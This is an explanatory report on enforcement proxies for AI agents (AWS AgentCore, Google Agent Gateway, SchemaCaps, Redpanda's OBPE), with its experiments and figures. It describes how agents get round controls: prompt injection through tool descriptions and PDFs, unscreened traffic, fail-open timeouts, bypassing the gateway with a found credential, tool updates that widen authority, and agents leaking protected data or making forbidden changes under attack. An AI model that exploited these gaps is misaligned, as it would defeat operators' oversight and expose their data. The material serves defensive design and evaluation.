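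AWS returns each generated policy next to the sentence it came from, and says that the document's owner still has to judge whether the two agree. TechRadar's *'It's truly unlike anything else out there today'* (2026) describes AWS Greenlight, a preview service that infers rules from a company's own data. Those rules may be harder to check because there may be no original sentence to compare them with.

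Before enforcing a set of rules, an administrator can put the engine in log-only mode. The engine then evaluates every call and records its decision, but the gateway forwards the call either way. For the test agent, a week of logs would reveal the mistake in `count < 4`, because there would be a refusal every night. To find the mistake in `count <= 40`, the administrator has to send an order that should fail, as with NGINX's lists, because no one would have ordered 40 machines that week.

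Operators can also forget to switch enforcement on. AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* warns that no policy can block a call while its engine is in this mode, even if the policy is marked as active. In Classmethod's *Confirm policy determination results in LOG_ONLY mode of Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Policy*, the tester requested a $2,000 refund that the rule should have refused, and the tool reported that it had processed the refund.

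### Adding a score to a rule

Cedar can compare numbers and match text, but it can't judge the text's meaning. In June 2026, AWS connected AgentCore's policies to Bedrock Guardrails, a service that screens text for harmful content, sensitive information and prompt injection (hidden instructions meant to redirect a model). AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026) says the service can screen the inputs of calls and the outputs of the resulting actions.

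A policy specifies which part of the call to screen and sets a threshold. When a call arrives, the screening service returns a score between 0 and 1, which the policy compares with the threshold. Jinno lists default thresholds of 0.2 for harmful content, 0.4 for prompt attacks and 0.2 for sensitive information.

Jinno's rule blocked an English threat every time he sent it. When he sent a Japanese threat four times through one type of connection, the gateway blocked it three times and let it through once. He thinks the score probably varied around the threshold of 0.2, and he had found earlier that Japanese text tended to score lower than English. Four attempts are too few to estimate an error rate, but the one miss shows that the same request no longer always gets the same answer.

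Cedar still compares numbers exactly, so it will always treat 0.21 as greater than 0.2. But an administrator can't work out which sentences will score 0.21 by analyzing the formula, so a policy that depends on a score loses much of what made Cedar easy to check. The administrator has to study the scores instead. AWS recommends recording them in log-only mode for days or weeks, then comparing them with examples that people have labelled as harmless or malicious. The threshold needs to be low enough to catch attacks but high enough to let legitimate requests through.

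The gateway can also fail to get a score at all. When Jinno wrote one policy to cover models from two providers, the gateway couldn't evaluate it for requests to one of the providers. It failed closed, refusing all of those requests, including harmless ones. Writing a separate policy for each provider solved the problem.

Screening would do little about the order for sixteen machines, because its arguments are a machine type, a number and a region, with no threat, personal data or hidden instruction to detect. It might have helped earlier if the agent had read instructions to order the machines on a web page fetched through the gateway. A check on the web tool's output could then have blocked the page before the model saw it.

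The tests by Jinno and by Classmethod, the Japanese cloud consultancy that published both, are independent of AWS, but they show only whether particular features worked on a handful of requests. They don't measure how well the gateway resists someone trying to get around it. The data-streaming company Redpanda has measured a Cedar-based proxy in a controlled experiment, which gives a better idea of what such rules prevent.

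### Limits that apply outside the gateway

If the test agent found the credential that `start_machines` uses and wrote a script to contact Amazon directly, it would bypass the gateway and all the policies above. Amazon's own checks on the account would still apply.

The first of these is the set of permissions attached to the credential, which AWS calls Identity and Access Management (IAM). They can restrict which types of machine the credential may start and which regions it may use. If the tool's credential allows only small machines in Ireland, Amazon will refuse the order for GPU machines whether it comes from the tool or from the script. This would also have contained two of the faults in the Cedar rules, the overly broad permit and the second tool, if `resize_group` used a similarly restricted credential. IAM is less suited to limiting the number of machines in an order, so an order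 for sixteen small machines might still get through.

AWS recommends the same approach for protecting data. Help Net Security's *AWS limits AI agents’ data access, even when manipulated* (2026) gives an example in which sales and finance staff use the same agent. The agent passes on information about the person asking, and the database returns only the records for that person's department. AWS advises customers to set up the underlying services to reject unauthorised requests "regardless of what the agent asks for". If a manipulated agent requested finance data on behalf of a salesperson, the database would not return it.

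A company with many Amazon accounts can also use AWS service control policies to set limits across all of them. These policies limit what users and programs in an account can do, regardless of their individual permissions, but don't grant any permissions themselves. A company could use one to forbid GPU machines in every account except its research team's. An administrator in a restricted account who mistakenly gave the test agent's tool too much access could not override that ban from within the account.

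Amazon also sets quotas on how much computing capacity an account can run at once. For rented machines, the quotas count processor capacity rather than the number of machines, and Amazon sets them separately for each region and group of machine types. An account that has never asked for large GPU machines often has little or no quota for them, and the order for sixteen would then fail even if the credential allowed it. Quotas are the only one of these outside limits that directly caps the total, so they also limit an agent that splits a large order into several small ones.

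But a quota applies to a whole account. If the test agent shares an account with a research team that has a quota of 128 GPUs, the agent could use all of them and leave the researchers with none. Giving the agent its own account with a small quota avoids this.

Amazon's own checks also have less information than the gateway about who made the request. If several agents share `start_machines`, their orders all reach Amazon with the tool's credential, so IAM can't apply a different limit to each agent. The gateway can, because it reads each caller's token. ITPro's *Trust and security top of mind* (2026) reports that AWS has since introduced IAM for Agents, which gives every agent and sub-agent its own identity and credentials. That could let administrators set narrower permissions for each agent, but only if the tools order machines with those credentials instead of a shared one.

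## Google's Agent Gateway and SchemaCaps: approved tools, and tools that change

The test agent's Cedar policy could limit only the arguments its author knew about, and a tool's developer can add new ones at any time. Google's Agent Gateway has the same problem because it controls agents mainly through a register of approved tools.

Agent Gateway is part of the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, Google's service for building and running agents. It has one mode for requests coming in to agents and another, called Agent-to-Anywhere, for requests they send out. The outbound mode is a policy proxy in the sense used here.

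### A register and an identity

The register, called Agent Registry, lists agents, tool servers and other addresses. Google's tutorial *Governing agentic workloads with Agent Gateway on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* uses it to build an assistant for mortgage reviewers. When the assistant starts, it reads the register and finds three tool servers for documents, income checks and company email, so its developers don't write the tools' addresses into its code.

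Each agent also needs its own identity, called a SPIFFE ID. SPIFFE is an open standard for naming programs and verifying those names with certificates. By default, the gateway blocks traffic from agents without a SPIFFE ID, according to Google Cloud's *Set up Agent Gateway*.

The gateway refuses an agent's request unless an administrator has granted the agent's identity permission to reach the destination. Registration alone isn't enough. A single grant can cover every agent in the organisation, which saves work but gives up most of the benefit of separate identities. Administrators can also permit unregistered destinations by host name, but Google Cloud recommends registering them because that allows rules about individual tools.

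The gateway matches host names exactly, without wildcards. This avoids mistakes like the `small*` rule for machine types, but it makes setup tedious because many Google services have several host names. The tutorial registers five variants for each service.

The gateway decrypts outbound traffic in the way described earlier for NGINX. Google Cloud's *Route Agent Runtime traffic through Agent Gateway* explains that Google's build process installs the gateway's certificate for agents deployed from source code. Developers who supply their own container must install it themselves.

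All of this applies only to agents configured to use the gateway. An administrator can get closer to complete mediation by setting an organisation-wide rule that blocks the deployment of any agent without an approved gateway. Agents created before 29 April 2026 can't use the gateway. According to Google Cloud, connecting an agent to the gateway also makes the Agent Engine Threat Detection service unavailable for that agent.

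### The header check

When the mortgage assistant calls a tool, the gateway first uses Identity-Aware Proxy (IAP), the Google service that decides whether an identity may reach a resource, to check whether the assistant's identity has permission for that tool server. This check runs once per request, when the gateway has the headers.

The name "header check" is slightly misleading for tool calls, because MCP puts the tool's name in the body. Google Cloud's *Delegate authorization with Service Extensions* explains that the gateway parses the MCP message so that rules can use details such as the tool's name. So a rule can allow one tool on a server and refuse another.

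A rule can also depend on whether a tool is labelled read-only. In the tutorial, the assistant may use only read-only tools on the email server. The rule treats a tool without this label as able to make changes and refuses the call. When a reviewer asks the assistant to email her a summary of an application, IAP refuses the call and the assistant replies that it can't send the message. In MCP the tool's developer supplies the label, so this rule works only if the developer labelled the tool honestly.

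The header check doesn't examine the arguments. If the administrator allowed the assistant to send email, Google's example rules wouldn't limit the recipients. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a security design for agents on Kubernetes, treats lists of permitted tools as necessary but insufficient for this reason. Its example is the call `scale(deployment, 0)`, which shuts down every running copy of a program. A rule that permits `scale` by name also permits this call, because it doesn't check the zero. Likewise, a grant for `start_machines` covers both of the test agent's orders, which the Cedar policy could tell apart.

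A company can add its own argument check by having the gateway send the whole request to a service the company writes. That service could apply limits like those in the Cedar policy. Google Cloud allows up to four custom authorisation policies on an outbound gateway and doesn't guarantee the order in which policies of the same type run. The gateway doesn't verify a custom service's certificate, so on an open network an impostor might be able to answer in the service's place and approve every request. Google therefore advises keeping the service inside the company's private network.

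### The body check

The other standard check covers the body, which the gateway streams to Model Armor, a screening service that looks for injected instructions, attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules, harmful content and sensitive data. Model Armor screens requests before they leave and replies before they reach the agent. Administrators choose whether it blocks, redacts or only logs what it finds. In the tutorial, it should remove the Social Security numbers from a family's tax records before the reviewer sees the summary.

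IAP, not Model Armor, checks whether the agent has permission to use the tool. Like Amazon's Guardrails, Model Armor would find nothing to flag in the order for sixteen machines, so the order could pass both IAP and Model Armor.

Google Cloud limits Model Armor's outbound body check to three formats: OpenAI's request format for language models, MCP, and Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol for messages between agents. Some traffic in these formats also passes without screening.

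| Outbound traffic | What Model Armor screens | Examples of what passes unscreened |
|---|---|---|
| Tools (MCP) | Tool calls and their replies, prompts fetched from the server, errors from running a tool | The list of tools, resources, notifications, streamed messages, protocol errors |
| Other agents (A2A version 1) | Ordinary messages and the cards that describe each agent | Streamed messages, most task operations, messages in earlier versions of A2A |
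| Language models (OpenAI format) | Chat requests and replies that are not streamed, embeddings (text converted to numbers) | Streamed requests and replies |

The integration doesn't screen documents such as PDFs either, so an instruction injected into a PDF attachment could reach the agent. Google does offer a separate way to send documents to Model Armor.

A script that orders machines through a cloud provider's ordinary web interface uses none of the three formats. The gateway can still decrypt the request and refuse it if the agent has no permission for that address. If the agent has permission, Model Armor doesn't screen the request.

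More seriously, Model Armor does not screen the list of tools. A malicious developer can hide instructions in a tool's description, which the model reads. The list is also how an agent learns that an approved tool has changed.

### When a check gives no answer

IAP and Model Armor are separate services that the gateway has to call, and either call may fail. The `timeout` setting is how long the gateway waits for an answer, and `failOpen` determines whether it forwards the request without one.

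The tutorial sets `timeout` to one second and `failOpen` to `true` for both checks. If IAP takes longer than a second, `failOpen` makes the gateway forward the request, even though IAP might have refused it. The gateway's default deny doesn't prevent this, because it applies only when the check completes and finds no permission.

Google's samples set `failOpen` inconsistently. Its English-language setup guides also use a one-second timeout, but with `failOpen: false`, so the gateway refuses a request when the check fails. A Chinese-language version of one of these guides, Google Cloud's *使用 Service Extensions 委派授權*, used `true` instead. These sample values don't establish the gateway's default, so administrators should set `failOpen` explicitly.

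*Before the Tool Call* (2026) formally describes authorisation for agents as a function of a tool call, the agent's identity record and a set of policies. The function must fail closed, returning "deny" if the policies are unavailable or the identity record is invalid, expired or suspended.

Companies don't always want to fail closed, because a broken check then stops legitimate work. Suppose a company's agents send 100,000 requests a day and one check in 10,000 times out. Failing closed would block ten requests a day, which the agents could retry. Failing open would let those ten through unchecked, but ten random requests would probably be harmless.

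But failures can have a common cause and happen together. If IAP went down for an hour, a company whose gateway fails closed would lose its agents for that hour, while one whose gateway fails open would run all of them without permission checks. A burst of requests could also cause failures, because Model Armor has a usage quota that an agent might exhaust by suddenly sending thousands of requests. If the gateway treated that as a failed check and failed open, it would stop screening during the burst, when screening is most needed.

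Whether a check should fail open or closed depends on what the agent does. The test agent's checks should fail closed, because missing a night of tests does much less harm than paying for 128 unneeded GPUs. The choice is harder for an agent that repairs outages, because the outage may also have broken the check, and failing closed would then block the repair. Because the two checks have separate settings, a company could let content screening fail open for that agent while the permission check still fails closed.

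Google recommends starting in a dry-run mode, in which IAP logs its decisions but blocks nothing, as in Amazon's log-only mode. The tutorial starts this way, so the reviewer's first request for an emailed summary succeeds even though a rule forbids it. The same request fails after she turns on enforcement.

That switch doesn't change `failOpen`, so the tutorial's finished gateway enforces its rules only when IAP responds within a second. An administrator who wants the gateway to block requests also has to check a third setting, Model Armor's log-only option.

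### How a compatible update adds authority

Even if both checks always return a decision, they apply to tools that somebody has already approved. *SchemaCaps* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) studies what happens when those tools change. A tool's schema lists the arguments it accepts and the values each can take. A user approves a tool, its developer publishes an update a few days later, and the agent starts using the new version.

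The main example in SchemaCaps is Desktop Commander, a tool server that lets an agent run commands on a computer. In version 0.1.34, its `execute_command` tool accepted a command and a time limit, and rejected any other argument. Version 0.1.35 added a `shell` argument, which selects the program that interprets the command. Every old call still worked, so a developer would call the update compatible. But different interpreters can process the same command differently, so a security rule written for one may no longer limit what the agent can run.

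Ameur and colleagues make the distinction precise. Let [S] be the set of calls that the old schema accepts and [S′] the set that the new one accepts. The update is compatible if

[S] ⊆ [S′]

so that every old call is still valid. Now let K be the arguments that may carry authority, meaning that their values can change what the tool acts on, where data goes, whose account it uses or how the action runs. Let π_K[S] be the combinations of values that those arguments can take in accepted calls. The update adds no authority if

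π_K[S′] ⊆ π_K[S]

so that every combination possible now was already possible before. The two conditions run in opposite directions. An update that keeps all the old calls and allows some new ones meets the first condition and may fail the second.

If a call leaves out an argument and the schema declares no default, Ameur and colleagues give the argument the value ⊥, meaning that the server decides. Suppose the developer of `start_machines` adds an optional `network` argument. Under the old schema, the only possible value for `network` was ⊥. Under the new one, it can be ⊥ or the name of any network, so the agent has a choice that it didn't have when the administrator approved the tool.

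### Three rules for approving a change

Ameur and colleagues compare three rules for when a person must approve a tool again. The strictest, pin, requires approval whenever the tool's definition differs from the approved one. Pin can cover the whole definition or only the schema. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* uses this rule with a gateway that stores a hash, a short fingerprint of the tool's description and schema, when the tool is approved.

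The compat rule requires approval only if some old calls would stop working. SchemaCaps, the paper's proposed rule, requires approval if the update might add authority, the server's identity changes, a tool loses its read-only label, or the software can't determine whether the new schema is wider. Until a person decides, the SchemaCaps proxy hides the tool from the model and refuses calls to it.

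The rules would treat changes to `start_machines` as follows.

| Change to the tool | Pin | Compat | SchemaCaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| New description, same arguments | Needs approval if pin covers the whole definition | Accepted | Accepted |
| New optional `network` argument | Needs approval | Accepted | Needs approval |
| `region` changes from optional to required | Needs approval | Needs approval | Accepted |
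| Same definition, but the tool now starts larger machines | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |

By default, SchemaCaps treats every argument as if it might carry authority, whatever its name. Ameur and colleagues also tried a version that flags arguments with suspicious names. A quarter of the arguments it flagged did not carry authority, and it found at most 60% of those that did. In a staged test, this version missed an update that let a deployment tool act on more than its test environment, because the argument's name, `env`, was not on its list of suspicious names.

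The staged tests replaced the language model with a simple program that always obeyed an injected instruction. Compat let through all four attacks that depended on a wider schema, while pin and the default SchemaCaps rule blocked them. One of the four attacks widened the schema in two updates. The first let a tool accept arguments that its schema didn't name, and the second named one of them. SchemaCaps required approval for the first update.

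None of the rules stopped a tool that kept its schema but changed its behaviour. A proxy that reads only tool definitions cannot detect this change.

### How often approved tools gained authority

To find out whether such updates occur in practice, Ameur and colleagues installed 604 releases of 39 public MCP servers, published between January 2025 and September 2026. They compared each release with the one before it and found 1,197 cases in which a tool's schema had changed. Of these changes, 580 were compatible, and 412 of those widened at least one argument or allowed new, unnamed arguments.

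Many of those 412 were probably harmless, since a longer list of sorting options also counts as wider. Two of the researchers therefore labelled a sample of arguments by hand, and the third settled their disagreements. They confirmed that at least 76 compatible changes, about 13% of the 580, added or widened an argument carrying authority. Such arguments included web addresses a tool could send data to and the project it acted on.

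Of the 84 changes that the name-based version had flagged, 62 came from two packages, and none came from MCP's official reference servers. The sample favoured popular packages and covered only servers that run on the user's own machine, whereas Google's tutorial uses remote ones. The study therefore shows that the problem exists in widely used software, but Ameur and colleagues don't claim to estimate how common it is.

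SchemaCaps also examines eight products that connect to MCP tools or scan them. None is known to ask for approval again because a tool's arguments have widened, though the behavior of two, Claude Desktop and Cursor, could not be determined. Microsoft's code editor VS Code ties approvals to the tool's name, so an approval survives the change. Google's rules for individual tools also match on the name, so they would still apply to a tool with a new argument.

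Pin would have caught every one of these changes, but people would have had to answer many more questions. For tools present in consecutive releases, the totals were:

| Rule | Approvals required |
|---|---|
| Pin, whole definition | 2,004 |
| Pin, schema only | 1,197 |
| SchemaCaps | 645 |
| Compat | 617 |

SchemaCaps and compat required almost the same number of approvals, but for different changes. Compat required approval for updates that broke old calls, and accepted all 412 of the wider ones. Even so, 645 approval requests are a lot. Ameur and colleagues acknowledge that people may start approving them without reading, and didn't measure how many of the requests a user would consider unnecessary.

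The lower number also has a security drawback. SchemaCaps ignores tool descriptions, so a developer could add hidden instructions to one without triggering a new approval. Model Armor wouldn't catch them either, because it doesn't screen the list of tools. A company that used both would still need to pin or scan the descriptions.

### Delay, and errors in the rule itself

The SchemaCaps proxy added 0.47 milliseconds to each call on a small two-processor machine, which users would not notice. Deciding on a changed tool took a median of 22 milliseconds, but one decision in a hundred took 2.6 seconds or more, and the slowest took 10.5 seconds. The proxy decides once for each change, but it holds other calls while deciding.

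If a company ran SchemaCaps as a custom check behind Google's gateway with the tutorial's settings, the slowest decisions would exceed the one-second limit, and the gateway would forward those calls unchecked. The company could avoid this by comparing schemas when a new version appears, before any agent calls the tool.

No program can correctly compare every possible pair of schemas. Ameur and colleagues found that the existing comparison program they rely on sometimes gives a wrong "yes", so they added a search for counterexamples to catch such errors. In a test on 600 artificial changes, an earlier version of their own rule silently accepted 27 of the 330 that added authority. For instance, it missed cases where an update removed a required argument and so left the choice to the server.

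The corrected rule accepted none of the 330, and none of the 333 in a second set. The same program generated both sets, so both may miss the same kinds of cases. The paper also includes a machine-checked proof that a series of updates can't add authority if no single update does. The proof assumes each comparison is correct, so it doesn't rule out errors in the comparison program. Ameur and colleagues disclose that they wrote the paper's text and code with the help of Claude, Anthropic's AI system, and that people did the labelling.

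### From the wording of a request to its effect

A schema describes what an agent can write in a request, but the request's effect also depends on things outside it. For example, when an agent calls `resize_group`, the group's template determines the type of machine. If someone has changed the template from small machines to GPU machines, the same call costs much more.

Zhou and Zhang describe one remedy, a translation step that turns a call and its arguments into the operation the call would perform and the resource and recipient it would affect. The proxy then checks whether the policy allows every one of those effects. If the translation step can't determine a call's effects precisely, it has to list every effect the call might have. This is safe, but it can block permitted work when the list includes effects that the tool can't produce.

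*Agenra* (2026), a language for writing agents' permissions, applies this idea to individual tools. Each tool has a declaration that connects its arguments to its effects. For an email tool, the effect is sending a message to a particular recipient, so the monitor checks the actual address. An email with two recipients counts as two effects. The monitor rejects any call with an argument that the declaration doesn't name, so a new `network` argument can't be used until someone updates the declaration.

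Declarations could also help when two tools have the same effect. An administrator could declare that both `start_machines` and `resize_group` start machines, and then write one rule for that effect.

But somebody has to write the declarations correctly and protect them from tampering. *The Gate Is Only as Honest as Its Contracts* (Iyer and Babu, 2026) makes this point about a gate that hides dangerous tools from the model, using contracts that state each tool's effects and risks. An attacker who can alter a contract doesn't need to deceive the model or break the gate, because the gate will apply its rules to false information.

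*Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) addresses cases where the declaration is unchanged but the provider delivers something different. Its method quarantines a newly acquired account, credential or computing environment and examines it before the agent can use it. If `resize_group` produced GPU machines, this kind of check could keep the test agent from using them. But the provider would already have started the machines, and the company might have to pay for them until somebody shut them down.

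## The Redpanda experiment: what a proxy prevented and what it cost

Rules about tools and arguments determine whether a call goes ahead, but they do little to control what a permitted call returns. Redpanda's *Agentic AI needs governance it can't ignore* (2026), a product announcement, gives an example in which a secret leaks without an attack, even though every permission check passes. An agent sorts support tickets in Jira, a service for tracking tasks and bugs, using an employee's credential. It needs one Jira board, but the credential gives it access to all fifty. A customer has pasted a secret key into a ticket. The agent reads the ticket, then repeats the key when someone asks it an innocent question.

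The company's remedy is a proxy called OBPE (out-of-band policy enforcement). In August 2026 the company's researchers described a simplified version and an experiment that measured how much it prevented and how much work it blocked. "Out-of-band" means that the rules are kept where the agent can't read or change them. The check happens in path, with OBPE acting on each request before it reaches the service and on each reply before it reaches the model.

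### From a tool call to a filtered reply

When an agent calls a tool, a part of OBPE called a connector translates the call into terms that the rules can use: an action such as `list` or `update`, a resource such as a Jira issue, and the names of the arguments and of the fields in the reply. OBPE can control only what the connector names, so no rule can mask a field that the connector leaves out.

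Someone has to write these connectors. Until mid-2025, MCP gave tools no way to declare the format of their replies, and most still don't declare one. The researchers cite a count of 1,856 tools on 100 popular open-source servers, of which only 234 declared a reply format. They wrote connectors by hand for Jira and ServiceNow, a service companies use to manage IT support.

OBPE then evaluates its rules, which use Cedar for the basic decision to permit or forbid. The team responsible for the data writes the main policy, and OBPE refuses any call that this policy doesn't permit. There are three possible outcomes:

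- Deny ends the exchange.
- Defer stores the call and sends nothing to the service until a named person decides.
- Permit lets the call continue, possibly in a reduced form.

OBPE first narrows a permitted request. If the agent asks for a list of issues, OBPE can add a condition to the query so that Jira returns only issues from the caller's team, and it can lower the maximum number of records. It can then remove whole records or individual fields from the reply, mask values, and search the remaining text for patterns such as keys. In the support example, the added condition would have limited the agent to one board, and the pattern search would have caught the pasted key if it matched a pattern in the rules.

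According to Redpanda's *Shape Tool Data with Data Policies* (2026), the commercial product offers much the same controls and can also restrict the values a caller may send. Amazon's basic Cedar policies, by contrast, either allow or refuse a whole call.

Deferral would suit the test agent. A rule could hold any order for more than four machines, and a developer who had added tests that need GPUs could approve it in the morning.

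To hold a call safely, the proxy must tie the approval to the exact request that the person saw, because otherwise the agent could change the order afterwards. The approval must also expire at a deadline, and the proxy must send the approved call only once. The prototype does none of this because it never sends held calls on, so the experiment tested only the holding.

The design also includes a "clamp", which could matter for provisioning. It lowers an argument to a set maximum, so an order for sixteen machines could become an order for four. Redpanda lists clamping among the product's features, but the researchers tested it only on artificial inputs because neither of their connectors supports it. An operator would also have to make the change visible, or a developer might not know why only four machines were created.

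### Why an agent's policy can't widen the owner's

Because a company may have many agents that use the same data, OBPE has two levels of policy. The data owner's policy limits what any agent can access. A second policy, specific to one agent, can narrow that agent's access further but can't grant any. The owner can therefore set the overall limit once and doesn't have to review each new agent.

The researchers prove this property for a model of the design. For each call, OBPE draws up a plan with three parts:

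Π = (g, ρ, η)

Here g is the decision to deny, defer or permit, ρ is the narrowed request, and η describes how to filter the reply. Suppose the owner's policy S lets agents send a query q, receive at most n issues and see the set of fields F_S. The policy A, for one agent, adds the condition t that an issue must belong to the agent's team. It also sets a maximum of 100 issues and allows only the fields F_A. The combined plan is

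query: q and t
maximum: min(n, 100)
fields: F_S ∩ F_A

An extra "and" can't match more issues, the smaller of two maximums can't exceed either one, and the overlap of two sets can't contain anything that's missing from one of them. The decisions combine in a similar way, with deny stricter than defer and defer stricter than permit, and the strictest applies. If T(Π) is the set of all exchanges that a plan allows, then

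T(Π_S,A) ⊆ T(Π_S)

so the two policies together never allow an exchange that the owner's policy alone would refuse. The credential C sets a separate limit. Any exchange that takes place must lie in both T(C) and T(Π_S,A). As in Cedar, the order of the restrictions doesn't matter.

The proof requires five conditions:

1. OBPE knows which agent sent each call, and every request and reply passes through it.
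2. OBPE refuses calls that the owner's policy doesn't permit, and the rules, connector and credential stay fixed during the comparison.
3. Conditions added to a query really do combine as "and". If an agent asks for issues that are urgent *or* overdue, and the service attaches the team condition only to "overdue", it will return every team's urgent issues. A connector that can't prevent this must refuse the call.
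4. Leaving a field out of an update keeps the stored value unchanged, and lowering a number really is the stricter direction.
5. Any outside facts that a decision depends on stay fixed while OBPE makes it, and a held call sends nothing.

The result covers only restrictions. A new permit in the owner's policy raises the maximum access allowed, so a careless permit does as much damage here as in Amazon's gateway. The result also doesn't cover partial masks. If one rule leaves the start of an account number visible and another leaves the end visible, neither is stricter, and OBPE applies them in a fixed order.

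Even when a restriction works correctly, an agent can receive records it hadn't received before. An agent that used to get the first 100 issues in the company may now get the first 100 of its own team's issues, including some it had never seen. It could have requested those issues before, so its access hasn't grown, but an administrator who compares the two lists might think it has.

The researchers separately checked whether the code follows the model, because a proof about the model doesn't show that. They planted faults in the program, and their tests caught all 23 that changed its behaviour.

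### How the trials worked

The researchers built imitations of Jira and ServiceNow and filled them with invented records. They wrote 71 tasks in 35 groups of related scenarios. They used four models as agents: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini. They combined these models with different kinds of protection to make 17 set-ups and ran every task three times in each, for a total of 3,621 trials. Every trial started with a fresh copy of the records.

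The main comparison was between agents whose instructions included six rules about handling data and the same agents with those rules plus OBPE. A third set-up had neither.

In twenty of the tasks, another model, Claude Opus 4.7, played an attacker. It talked to the agent and tried to get it to break the rules, changing its approach after each reply for up to fifteen turns. The researchers didn't tell it how OBPE worked or what its policy was, and it didn't attack the connector. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about attackers who study the proxy itself.

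The researchers used logs of what each program sent and received to identify trace failures, their main security measure, without needing a model to judge the results. A trial failed if protected data reached the model, an exact protected value appeared in the final answer, or a forbidden change went through.

Usefulness did need a judge, so Claude Opus 4.8 decided whether the agent had fulfilled the task, and GPT-5 gave a second opinion. The two agreed in 87.2% of trials, and no person resolved the disagreements. GPT-5 was also one of the agents, and Claude Opus 4.8 came from the same model family as the attacker and two of the agents, so the usefulness figures are less reliable than the security ones.

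The researchers were testing their own design, which their employer sells. But they set the tasks, the scoring and the reasons for excluding a trial before starting, and they released the transcripts, so others can recheck the analysis without paying for new model calls.

### What the proxy prevented

The table gives the simple rates across all four models, with Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge of usefulness.

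| Outcome | No rules, no proxy | Six written rules | Six rules and OBPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any trace failure | 63.3% | 57.6% | 0.2% |
| Protected data reached the model | 55.1% | 52.1% | 0.0% |
| Exact protected value in the answer | 27.5% | 3.7% | 0.2% |
| Forbidden change completed | 8.1% | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Task fulfilled | 83.2% | 79.1% | 60.9% |
| Safe and useful | 19.1% | 22.0% | 58.9% |

The written rules cut the share of answers containing exact protected values from 27.5% to 3.7%. But protected data still reached the model in about half the trials. The agents often seem to have read the data and then left it out of the final answer, which protects it only weakly if a later message can persuade the agent to reveal it.

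OBPE stopped the data before the agent could read it. The trace failure rate fell from 57.6% to 0.2%, a drop of 57.4 percentage points. The researchers rely on a smaller figure, 41.2 points (95% confidence interval 27.7 to 54.9), which gives each group of related tasks equal weight. The largest of the 35 groups contained twelve tasks and 23 groups contained only one, so a single scenario could dominate a simple average. OBPE did better than the written rules in 23 of the 34 groups that could be compared and equally well in the other eleven.

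Agents with only the written rules failed more often under attack than on ordinary tasks. Under attack, they failed in 173 of 231 completed runs (74.9%), compared with 2 of 227 (0.9%) for agents with OBPE.

A result near zero is less surprising than it looks because the researchers assembled both the policies and the tasks. The trials mainly test whether a proxy enforces suitable rules once it has them, not whether a busy data owner at a real company would write such rules. The researchers acknowledge that OBPE can't repair a ceiling that is valid but mistaken.

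*Prompts Don't Protect* (2026) reports a similar result for a simpler proxy, which hides unauthorised tools from the model and also refuses calls to them. Without the proxy, three models made unauthorised tool calls at rates between 48.5% and 68.5%. Even when the prompt listed the allowed tools, up to 37% of adversarial attempts went unblocked. With the proxy the rate was zero, as expected if every tool call has to pass through it. How often the models broke written rules when nothing enforced them is probably the more informative result in both experiments.

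The table's row on forbidden changes is the relevant one for the order of sixteen machines, because an order is an action and hiding parts of the reply would come too late to stop it. OBPE reduced forbidden changes from 5.5% to zero. That is encouraging, but the changes were edits to records in an imitation of Jira or ServiceNow, and no task involved provisioning. The only write control that ran end to end was one that keeps an agent from setting certain fields. The commercial product's broader write controls weren't part of the experiment, and limits on cumulative totals existed only as a design.

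### Which controls did the work

The researchers also added the controls one layer at a time, using Claude Sonnet 4.6.

| Controls in use | Trials without a trace failure | Tasks fulfilled | Safe and useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions on calls, narrowed queries and filtered records | 46.7% | 75.1% | 21.8% |
| Also removes fields | 69.4% | 70.0% | 37.6% |
| Also masks fields and guards writes | 88.6% | 65.7% | 51.9% |
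| Also searches text for patterns | 100.0% | 66.2% | 63.0% |

Choosing which calls and records to allow prevented failure in fewer than half the trials. Failures often involved a sensitive field inside a record that the agent was entitled to see, like the key in the customer's ticket. A proxy that only allows or refuses calls would have to withhold the whole ticket to protect the key. The 100% in the last row applies to these tasks, and the researchers don't claim that pattern searches find every secret in ordinary text.

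The experiment also tested an alternative that looked cheaper, in which a second model reviews each answer before the user sees it. It had a trace failure rate of 58.6%. The reviewer could replace a bad answer, but by then the agent had already read the data and made any forbidden change. This set-up also needed 930 extra model calls, and the reviewer sometimes threw out a useful answer. The comparison is a little unfair to reviewers in general, because one that inspected tool calls before they ran might have done better.

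Thirty-nine trials in the experiment didn't finish, nearly all because of a fault in the program that ran the attacker. If every missing security result in the main comparison had gone against OBPE, the reduction would have been 33.8 points rather than 41.2.

A second fault broke the third condition of the proof. In 116 trials of the main comparison, the imitation service mishandled a query after OBPE had added a condition to it, and in 65 of those it applied a broader filter than it should have. Leaving out all 116 trials gives a reduction of 40.5 points, so the fault barely affected the average. But it happened in a service that the researchers had built for the experiment, and a real company would have to make sure that every service it connects handles added conditions correctly.

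### The cost in completed tasks

With OBPE, the agents fulfilled 60.9% of tasks, down from 79.1%. But the researchers estimate that the share of trials that were both safe and useful rose by 21.8 points (interval 9.5 to 35.2), again giving each group of tasks equal weight. Based on GPT-5's judgements, the gain was 19.1 points.

Both can be true because a task counts as fulfilled even if the policy should have stopped it, as when an agent makes a forbidden change that the user asked for. A trial counts as safe and useful only if it has no trace failure, the agent finished the allowed work with the expected tool, and its answer does not reveal a protected fact by paraphrasing it.

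Take 100 typical trials, using the simple rates. With only the written rules, the agents fulfilled about 79 tasks, but only 22 of those safely, so 57 jobs got done in a way that broke the policy. With OBPE they fulfilled about 61 tasks, 59 of them safely. The company loses 18 finished jobs and gains 37 that it would actually want. (These simple rates give a larger gain than 21.8 because the bigger groups count for more.)

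It is harder to say how much legitimate work was lost. The policy was meant to refuse ten of the 71 tasks and hold two more for approval, but the scoring treated all twelve as work to complete. With OBPE, the agents fulfilled none of the twelve, which is what the owner wanted for at least the ten. If the agents with only written rules had fulfilled all twelve, those tasks would account for 16.9 of the 18.2 points. They probably didn't fulfil every one, so some of the loss must have come from tasks the policy allowed.

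The agents fulfilled 71.7% of the 54 tasks that OBPE was supposed to allow in reduced form, compared with 90.0% of the five tasks it was supposed to let through unchanged. An agent may struggle when a field it expected is missing, or may treat a filtered list as complete and give a wrong total.

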